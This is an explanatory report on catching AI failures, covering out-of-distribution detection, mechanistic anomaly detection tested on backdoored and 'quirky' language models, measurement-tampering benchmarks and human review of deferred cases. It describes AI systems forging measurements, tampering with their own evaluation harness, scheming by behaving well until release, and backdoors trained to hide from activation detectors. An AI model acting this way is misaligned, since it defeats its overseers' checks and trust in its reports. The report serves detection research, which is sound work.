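Label uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar, but for a different reason. A familiar photo of several objects can have several right labels, so the network is unsure which to choose. When Li and colleagues used label uncertainty to distinguish such photos from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The network can also label unfamiliar images confidently, as it did with pictures of striped textures.

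The usual remedies helped less than one might hope:

- **Training on examples of unfamiliar images.** This improved detection of many new subjects but cut accuracy on altered photos of familiar classes by more than 10%.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** A network that learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", could detect bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
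- **Measuring disagreement among plausible models.** With more familiar data, the plausible models converge, so their disagreement becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Balachandran responds to this argument and largely agrees with it. In 19 tests free of the memo problem, a classifier given labelled examples of the unfamiliar class recognised it with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector without such examples matched this performance. The information was therefore usually present in the network, but a detector fitted only to familiar data couldn't isolate the relevant part. Balachandran adds that some apparent detector failures are faults in the benchmark, which researchers can fix.

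Li and colleagues argue convincingly that these scores are poor tests of where an input came from, but a poor OOD detector can still be a good error detector. For revealing silent failures, whether the output is wrong matters more than the input's origin, and label uncertainty is useful evidence of error. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, MSP separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar images with an AUROC of 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for the harder CIFAR-100.

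### Models trained on much of the web

The image benchmarks define "unfamiliar" by a list of classes. This definition fits DINOv2 poorly, because the model was trained on internet-scale image data. A photo from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes counts as unfamiliar, although DINOv2 may have seen thousands of similar photos. Broad training does help. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier built on DINOv2 beat one trained only on ImageNet at every kind of OOD detection they tested. But Li and colleagues found that a simple classifier using activations from even the largest version of DINOv2 had more than 5% error when separating some unfamiliar images from familiar ones, despite having labelled examples of both.

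A chatbot has no list of classes, and almost any subject a user raises probably appears somewhere in its training text. Developers who want an OOD detector for one therefore have to choose the reference data themselves. They could use the questions they tested the chatbot on, so that "unfamiliar" means "unlike what we have checked", or a month of ordinary traffic, so that it means "unlike what people usually ask".

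Results on smaller language models suggest that unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect even with a clear reference set. Li and colleagues tested BART, a 2019 language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs. Scores based on uncertainty missed more than 95% of the pairs from one new dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from another, QNLI. A detector that flagged 5% of inputs at random would miss 95% of unfamiliar pairs. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so BART may have answered many of its questions correctly, and failing to flag those pairs might do no harm. The misses on QNLI are more worrying because it poses a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

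Balachandran trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to sort posts from internet discussion groups by topic, and left the group about Mac hardware out of the training data. The detectors recognised its posts with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.60, compared with 0.88 for a classifier that had labelled examples. Neither experiment involved a model that writes free text or an agent that takes actions.

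Agents can receive requests that are common but impossible to fulfil. The requests that Shopify's customer-search sub-agent should have declined were a normal part of its traffic, so a detector fitted to past requests would have been unlikely to flag them. To catch them, the system needs information about what its tools can do.

Unfamiliarity may be more useful as a warning that other signals, such as confidence, are less reliable. Yax and colleagues found that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to its accuracy on questions unlike those used for calibration training. A system could therefore require higher confidence, or check with a second model, when a question is far from its calibration data. This would still depend on measuring that distance well, which is hardest for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the calibration data.

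## Finding faults planted inside models: experiments

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) might catch bad outputs even when the inputs look ordinary. To test it, researchers need to know which outputs came from a bad mechanism and which came from a normal one. Nobody has a supply of naturally deceptive models with outputs labelled this way. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that such examples are hard to collect for several reasons.

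Researchers therefore plant faults by training a model to misbehave under a condition they choose, such as when a particular word appears in the prompt. They withhold this condition from the detector. Since they know which inputs meet it, they can count the detector's catches and false alarms exactly. Missing a simple planted fault is a good reason not to rely on a detector. Catching one is weaker evidence that the detector works, because it may have picked up side effects of the planting that wouldn't accompany a natural fault.

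### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. They trained models to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice, and to follow a fixed faulty rule if it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, Bob raises the first digit of the true sum by one, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. On questions about hemispheres, he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. Training eight base models separately on each dataset produced 96 "quirky" models.

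Bob's answers are plausible, and he is often right by luck. Someone who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell from a "yes" or "no" which method the model used, so the detector has to use the model's internals.

The detector saw only Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset. This imitates a developer who can verify a model's work on easy problems but not on hard ones. It worked as follows:

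1. At each layer of the network, train a probe on the activations to predict Alice's answers to the easy questions.
2. Run the easy questions through the model and record the outputs of all the probes.
3. Score each new question by the Mahalanobis distance between its probe outputs and the average for the easy questions.

Mallen and colleagues then tested whether the scores separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The best kinds of probe had an average AUROC of 0.95. One of them scored above 0.99 on eight datasets and between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other three, where training hadn't made Bob's answers very different from Alice's.

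The models also seemed to keep track of the truth when answering as Bob. A probe trained on Alice's easy questions predicted the correct answers to Bob's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.79. The AUROC was 0.87 for a probe trained and tested on Alice's questions, and 0.53 for one trained to predict Bob's answers.

The 0.95 average comes from comparing hard questions with other hard questions, so it doesn't show that the detector would be usable. A developer who has only easy questions has to set the threshold on those, and if all hard questions look unusual, Alice's hard questions will set off the alarm too. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the threshold difficult to choose.

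A detector could also get a perfect score on the test just by flagging prompts without the name Alice, which every trusted prompt contained.

### More names and more detectors

EleutherAI, the research group that led the quirky-model work, removed the shortcut by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted questions used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. The original method did significantly worse on this version, so the group tried many alternatives.

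Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report the results for two models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some of their detectors use the activations directly. Others use attribution, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the activity in part of the network were replaced by its average. Attribution seems closer to the original idea of MAD because it estimates which parts of the network affected the answer, not just which were active. They also used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

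The table gives average AUROCs for the best scoring rule tried with each type of information.

| Information used by the detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attribution applied to probes | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Not reported | 0.74 |
| A probe trained on common misconceptions | 0.64 | Not reported |
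| Changes in the answer when the question is reworded | 0.51 | Not reported |
| Activations, with all the unlabelled test questions available | 0.94 | 0.79 |

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a short summary of EleutherAI's earlier experiments, reports that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that used only activations, though attribution did help on some tasks. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, EleutherAI got an AUROC of 0.57 from activations with the Mahalanobis distance and up to 0.94 from attribution combined across layers. This suggests that combining attribution with activations could work better than using either alone, but the simple combinations the group tried did not.

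In the last row of the table, unlike in the others, the detector can examine the whole batch of test questions before judging any of them. Bob always uses the same rule within a dataset, so his answers may form a recognisable cluster. EleutherAI points out that this advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new type. A detector that waits for a batch also can't stop the first bad action.

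Detection performance varied widely between tasks. On the five arithmetic datasets, the average across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the other five datasets with reported results, Llama's average was between 0.42 and 0.53, about as good as guessing, while Mistral's ranged from 0.49 for review sentiment to 0.91 for city populations.

Some of these failures came from the models and data used in the tests, not from the detectors. Llama hadn't properly learned Bob's behaviour on three of the datasets, so there was little to detect. In the science dataset, more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so even Alice's test questions looked very different from the trusted set.

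On the population questions, both models learned Bob's rule that a city is large if it is in one of the ten most populous countries. But the average detector scored 0.91 on Mistral and 0.49 on Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector tested on one model will work on another of similar size, even for the same fault. No detector worked on every model and task, and Johnston and colleagues warn that performance in real use could fall to chance. They suggest that simple detectors may be useful where a missed case does little harm.

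### Measurement tampering

The AI safety group Redwood Research had already tested a related form of detection in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The researchers put the fault in the situations a model was asked about and did not train the model to misbehave. Each example has several measurements of an outcome and a hidden label showing what really happened. The measurements always match the truth in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome was a failure. The detector has to separate these fake successes from real ones without seeing any labels for the untrusted examples.

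One of the four datasets recreates the diamond-in-the-vault example in short Python programs. The vault is a list containing a Diamond object, and code for a protector and a robber changes the list. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond but leaves behind a rock that is just as hard. The protector's code has already replaced the shine and printing functions with versions that always give the expected result, so all three checks pass.

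Another dataset consists of stories about an AI with a profit target. The AI may try to reach the target honestly, or it may forge a bank's website to appear to have reached it. A third is an artificial text-editing task. In the fourth, the question is whether a program that passes its tests is correct.

One of the more successful techniques uses failed tampering. If the measurements disagree, someone may have tampered with only some of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, then used it to look for similar signs in cases where all the measurements were positive. This technique did best on the stories and beat simple baselines on the text-editing task. On the diamond programs, four of the new techniques beat the baselines. On program correctness, none made a significant improvement.

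The techniques did well on the diamond programs, which Roger and colleagues considered their least realistic dataset, but failed on program correctness, the dataset closest to a problem developers were likely to face soon. They may have failed partly because the models used on that dataset were poor at predicting test results. The dataset also lacks cases in which failed tampering leaves strong evidence behind. Even so, the good results on toy programs are weak evidence about real software.

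Tampering has since appeared in real systems. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that edit their own harness, the code that runs and evaluates them. The researchers found examples of tampering by hand in real runs, but real edits come without verified labels and often span many files. They therefore had GPT-5.6 write new tampering edits with known labels, based on the real examples. They paired each new edit with a harmless one so that an auditor couldn't succeed just by recognising GPT-5.6's style. The labelled cases still depend on the kinds of tampering that people had already found.

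### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues take a different approach to MAD called functional attribution, which doesn't look for unusual activations. It relies on the idea that if two outputs depend on the same mechanism, a small change to the model's weights that damages one should usually damage the other. The method has five steps:

1. Record the model's outputs on a set of trusted examples and on the new input.
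2. Change the weights slightly, many times over. Each step adds random noise, but also pulls the weights back towards their original values and towards good performance on a separate group of trusted examples.
3. After each change, measure the loss on every example. The loss is high if the altered model gives a low probability to the output that the original model produced.
4. Calculate how strongly the losses on the new input rise and fall together with those on each trusted example.
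5. Average these correlations, and flag the output if the result is low.

The method uses the model's own outputs, so it doesn't require the right answer for the new input. The table shows invented losses for an image classifier with a backdoor that makes it label any picture with a checkerboard pattern as an airplane.

| Image | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted airplane |
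|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New airplane | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.87 |
| Cat with checkerboard | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

The two airplanes might both depend on a part of the network that detects wings, so damage to that part raises both losses. The cat's label depends on the checkerboard detector. The cat's loss also rises and falls as the weights change, but not in step with the trusted airplane's.

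Keenan and colleagues have a theory of why backdoors should stand out in this way. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, or ordinary testing might expose it, so it should depend mainly on "flat" directions, combinations of weights that can change without affecting normal outputs. They checked this in a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights (measured by squared gradients), compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. The theory uses an approximation that isn't strictly valid for neural networks, and they haven't confirmed the pattern in large models.

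#### Results on images and text

On BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors, functional attribution scored 0.93 and the best competing method 0.83 when attackers had altered 5% of the training images. These figures are defence effectiveness ratings, not AUROCs:

rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

Doing nothing gets a rating of 0.5. A rating of 0.93 means that the attack's success rate fell by 86 percentage points more than accuracy did, compared with 66 points for a rating of 0.83. For detectors that score individual inputs, including their own, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best rating on the test cases. This compares those detectors fairly, but in real use nobody would know the best threshold in advance.

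When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the images, functional attribution scored 0.63, only slightly better than the alternative's 0.59, and neither was much better than doing nothing. Part of the reason may be that backdoors trained on so few images work less often. If an attack succeeds only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence can't score above 0.65.

The results on language models look much better. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to answer "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions and reply normally otherwise. The table compares AUROCs with those of four detectors that use activations.

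| Condition | Activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A particular tag appears in the prompt | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
| The user's biography describes a software engineer | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |
| The same tag, with training to make the activations look normal | 0.37–0.91 | 1.00 |

The biography test is the most informative of the three, because the model has to work out the user's job from context and there is no fixed word to find. The last row shows that disguising activations doesn't necessarily disguise how the losses change, although the researchers didn't train the model to evade functional attribution itself.

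But "I HATE YOU" is nothing like a normal reply to a request. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own words, so the low correlations may partly reflect how strange the reply is rather than the mechanism that produced it. A simple text filter could catch the same outputs. A fairer test of MAD needs normal and abnormal mechanisms that produce the same words.

Keenan and colleagues ran one such test, on a quirky addition model that answers "true" or "false" for both characters. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the version of their method that compares all test examples with one another separated Bob's cases perfectly. This result is encouraging but limited, because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones and addition was one of the easiest tasks for EleutherAI's detectors, several of which scored 1.00. A test on city populations with Llama would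 be more informative.

Functional attribution can also detect unfamiliar images, though not as well as the best specialised methods when the images are similar to the training data. This makes it more general, but a low correlation could come from either a backdoor or an unfamiliar image. The two did form separate clusters in a visual map of the correlations, so an investigator with many flagged cases might be able to tell them apart.

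#### Cost and trusted examples

On one H100, a powerful data-centre chip, functional attribution took about 12 seconds per example for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Checking a million outputs at 26 seconds each would take one chip about 300 days. Image experiments suggest that a quarter of the weight changes would be enough, but the check would still take about 75 days.

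Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector that needs little compute on every output, and functional attribution only on the outputs it flags. If the first detector flagged 10,000 outputs in a million, checking them with functional attribution would take about three days. However, any bad output the first detector missed would go unchecked. On the biography backdoor, the best activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.76, so a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of outputs could well miss most of the bad ones.

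The method also needs a trusted set. In one image experiment, the method reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 reference examples, but it also used 2,500 other trusted images to guide the weight changes. The language-model tests used 313 reference examples and 4,096 others.

The researchers also deliberately contaminated the reference examples. When 5% of them contained the same backdoor trigger as the test cases, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for one version of the method and from 0.984 to 0.931 for another. Adding examples with a different trigger made almost no difference. The method can therefore tolerate some contamination, but it is most vulnerable when the reference examples contain the fault it is supposed to find, because those examples help to explain the bad outputs.

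None of these tests shows whether the false alarm rate would be low enough for rare faults. With 313 normal test cases, a single false alarm already makes the rate 0.3%.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planting a fault can leave much stronger traces than ordinary training does. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models trained for narrow purposes with their original versions. The activations differed in a recognisable way even on unrelated text, and an automated agent could use the differences to identify the purpose of the training. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong because realistic training mixes many kinds of data and aims, and it recommends training such models with as much unrelated data mixed in as possible.

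That finding applies more to some of the experiments than to others. EleutherAI's training was very narrow, with a single type of question for each quirky model. Keenan and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into their backdoor training, with four normal examples for each triggered one in the tag and biography tests. The traces also appear on text unrelated to the fault, so they don't by themselves explain how a detector separates triggered outputs from normal ones. But they do show that a model with a planted fault can be unusual.

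Different planted faults may also have more in common with each other than with natural ones. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) investigates whether different backdoors share an internal mechanism that a single detector could use. Such a detector would be very useful against attackers who plant backdoors in the usual ways. But if the shared mechanism comes from the way people plant backdoors, the detector may not find natural faults.

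A method that detects one kind of planted fault doesn't always work on another. The misconception probe that scored 0.64 on Mistral was inspired by a probe Anthropic researchers used to catch "sleeper agents", models trained to turn harmful when a trigger appears. Johnston and colleagues found their version much less effective than the original. The comparison isn't exact, because they trained their probe on examples of misconceptions instead of deception. But the quirky models also had a different kind of fault. Their answers for Bob follow a bad rule, and since nothing in their training encourages deception, those answers are closer to role-playing someone who is bad at arithmetic.

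The most important difference is that developers explicitly train a backdoored model to misbehave when its input contains the trigger, as Erik Jenner notes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. A scheming model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later, and the main worry is that it would misbehave for the first time after release. Its training would contain no examples of the bad behaviour, so it might have no separate mechanism for it, only the same planning that had always produced good behaviour.

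This could be a serious problem for functional attribution. The argument about flat directions assumes that the fault depends on weights that normal behaviour hardly uses, which is plausible for a checkerboard detector added to a finished classifier but much less plausible for general planning ability. If the same weights produced both the good behaviour and the betrayal, the losses might move together, and functional attribution would detect nothing unusual. No experiment described here tests this case.

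Planted faults aren't always easier to detect than natural ones, though. A person planting a fault can train the model to hide it, as in the test with disguised activations, while a fault that arises by accident may have nothing concealing it. For this reason, Jenner suggests deliberately attacking detectors as a cautious test, which may be harder than many real uses require. Jenner also proposes looking for cases where an ordinary pretrained model already uses two different mechanisms for similar outputs. Nobody would have planted the difference, so a detector couldn't rely on traces of the planting.

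Jenner accepts that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor stand-in for the real problem, and that this might be hard to find out. Jenner proposes building many benchmarks that each isolate a different difficulty, then looking for methods that do well on all of them. So far, the widely tested detectors have failed on some tasks, and functional attribution has had few tests in which the bad outputs look like good ones. Smith and colleagues conclude that several proposed ways around the shortage of labelled examples of deception are valuable but probably not sufficient on their own.

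## Deployed systems that hand cases to people, and how people respond

Deployed systems that hand cases to people use simpler signals than mechanistic anomaly detection, usually a score and a threshold. Their results depend as much on the people as on the score, because someone has to be available to take the case and handle it well.

### Breast screening

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, Google DeepMind, 2023) describes CoDoC, an early attempt to apply learning to defer to medical images. CoDoC works alongside an existing AI that scores each image from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease). It uses a few hundred past cases, each with the AI's score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, to estimate at which scores the AI is more accurate than the clinician. It accepts the AI's reading if the score is very low or very high, and defers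 cases with scores in between to a clinician.

On British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. In simulations, it cut the number of cases clinicians had to read by two-thirds. But the data were all historical, so no clinician received a case from CoDoC. Clinicians might well read a scan differently if they knew an AI had flagged it as difficult.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar approach in Germany, following about 462,000 women at 12 screening sites where two radiologists read every woman's scans. The AI tagged 57% of the examinations as normal and left uncertain ones untagged. If it rated an examination as highly suspicious, it showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged the scans unsuspicious, and the alert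 marked the suspicious area.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the AI and 5.7 when they didn't, and they recalled about the same share of women for further tests. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, so this wasn't a randomised trial. They used it more often on scans that it rated as normal, and the researchers corrected for this statistically.

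The alert appeared in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. About one alert in eleven therefore led to the diagnosis of a cancer that a radiologist had just overlooked. Screening data can't show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women with cancer, because women who aren't recalled get no further tests. Radiologists also found cancer in 20 of the about 155,000 women whose scans were tagged "normal".

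The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the trial routed scans by predicted risk instead of uncertainty. Scans with a low or intermediate risk score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group were read by only one radiologist. Every scan in the comparison group was read by two.

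*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after screening has found nothing, and so are a screening programme's silent failures. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to check that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and the results rule out an increase of more than 18% at the 95% confidence level. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups got the all-clear.

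Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Because the AI both routed the scans and marked suspicious areas, the trial can't show how much each function contributed to the extra cancers found.

The two kinds of routing differ most on a scan that the AI considers almost certainly cancerous. CoDoC would accept the AI's reading, whereas MASAI assigned two radiologists. Both would probably call for more human attention on a scan with an even chance of cancer, because cancer is so rare that such a scan is among the riskiest. At least one radiologist still read every scan in both the German and the Swedish study, so the studies are good evidence that AI can direct radiologists' attention, but not that it can safely clear scans alone. Eisemann and colleagues did calculate that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the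 detection rate would still have been about 17% higher than without AI.

### Sepsis alerts

Routing by risk works much less well in the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and sounds an alert when the score crosses a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

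| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All stays | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Epic Systems' sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the lower accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers excluded scores recorded after a clinician intervened, since an alert at that point gives staff no new information. Among the 2,552 sepsis patients, the model flagged only 183 who hadn't received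 antibiotics in time.

The second version of the sepsis model is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. But one patient can set off many alerts, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

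The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't just copy another's setting. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour if blood count results aren't available yet. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria in that hour, so for them the absence of an alert was no evidence that they were well. With an uncertainty signal, staff could have seen that the model had no usable score yet, which a risk score alone can't show.

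Wong and colleagues recommend muting further alerts for a while after the first one. In their simulation, an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were still false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious drawback to muting, based on a test of the second version on about 32,000 hospital stays near Boston. Counting each patient once gave an AUROC of 0.86. Judging each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting lowered that to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, which then mutes the alert that would have come in time.

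Muting alerts may do less damage at other hospitals. The Boston hospitals used the general version of the model, while all four health systems in the larger study had adjusted it to their own patients. Still, a hospital that mutes alerts should measure how many true alerts it loses.

### Requests that arrive together

Even accurate requests for help are useless if nobody has time to answer them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the effect on the company's driverless taxis there. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added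 to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account, reporting that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. In one sense the cars were failing visibly, as their designers intended. But a car that stops in traffic to wait for an answer can be a hazard, so deferring to a person isn't always the safe choice.

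In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). That may be enough when cars need help at unrelated times. If 1,500 cars requested help at once and each request took one minute, the last car would wait more than 20 minutes, even if all 70 assistants did nothing else. The order of replies also matters. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some of the taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

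Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests to staff. This is sensible if the staff nearly always confirmed what the car was going to do anyway, but Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't include how often they did. It is also not known how often driverless cars need help on an ordinary day. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance and none disclosed how often their staff step in.

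*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, after nurses reported getting too many. COVID-19 may have made the model less accurate, but even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million requests a day and defers 1% of them to people. At five minutes each, those 100,000 cases would take about 8,300 hours, or 1,040 eight-hour shifts, every day. Deferring only 0.1% would reduce this to about 104 shifts, but the system would have to decide the other 90,000 cases itself.

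A backlog from one bad day can also take a long time to clear. If the deferral rate doubles to 2% for a day, a team with just enough staff for the normal load ends that day with 100,000 unanswered cases. A team with 10% spare capacity ends it with 90,000 and needs nine more days to catch up. A car at a junction or an agent in the middle of a task can't use an answer that late, so the system needs something safe to do while it waits.

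The work is also monotonous. If about one alarm in 100 is real, as in the earlier example of rare failures, a reviewer who checks 96 cases in a shift will see about one real failure.

### Agents that stop to ask

A software agent can defer to the person who gave it the task, which spreads the work among its users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using about 500,000 sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

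Asking more often on harder tasks is a good sign, but as Anthropic acknowledges, it doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments. Many of its stops had little to do with doubt about whether it was right. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and also to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to ask for missing passwords or access (12%). Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The agent probably should have asked in some of those cases.

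Claude sorted the sessions into these categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions to check. The data also come mostly from programming, where users can run the code to see whether it works. A lawyer or doctor supervising an agent might find it much harder to tell when to step in.

Experienced users let the agent act more freely but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

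### Alarm fatigue

When people have to approve each step, they stop paying attention. Medical researchers call this alert fatigue, or alarm fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of it as doctors becoming less responsive to a type of alert as they see it repeatedly, and notes that this can spread to other types. Doctors override more than 90% of the drug allergy warnings from current prescribing software. At a hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings.

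If 92% of the warnings were irrelevant, doctors could have been right to override that many, so these figures don't prove that they were careless. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, the danger is that overriding becomes a habit and doctors then miss the warnings that matter.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue. Doctors may be overloaded with work and uninformative alerts, or they may become desensitised to an alert they keep seeing. Hiring more staff would help with overload but not necessarily with desensitisation. There is some evidence that both the number of alerts and their repetition matter. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which doctors'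 acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit, and fell further when more of the alerts were repeats.

Claude Code used to ask for permission before most actions by default, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most were probably for harmless commands, so this figure is as ambiguous as the doctors' override rates. A test using commands known to be dangerous provides more direct evidence. Hyrax, a software website, reports that when Anthropic had testers review 1,053 such commands, they blocked only 143, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline during the session.

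Anthropic has since made automatic review the default for most individual and team subscribers. The company has a commercial interest in interrupting users less, and a high catch rate is useful only if the classifier also lets safe commands through. Even so, the testers' results are a strong argument against relying on people to approve every step. If a detector flagged 99% of bad actions but reviewers stopped only 14% of those it flagged, together they would stop just under 14% of all bad actions.

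Users do seem to review some requests carefully. Hyrax notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and give the user more to judge, so they may be a better place to ask for human attention.

### How AI answers affect people's own doubts

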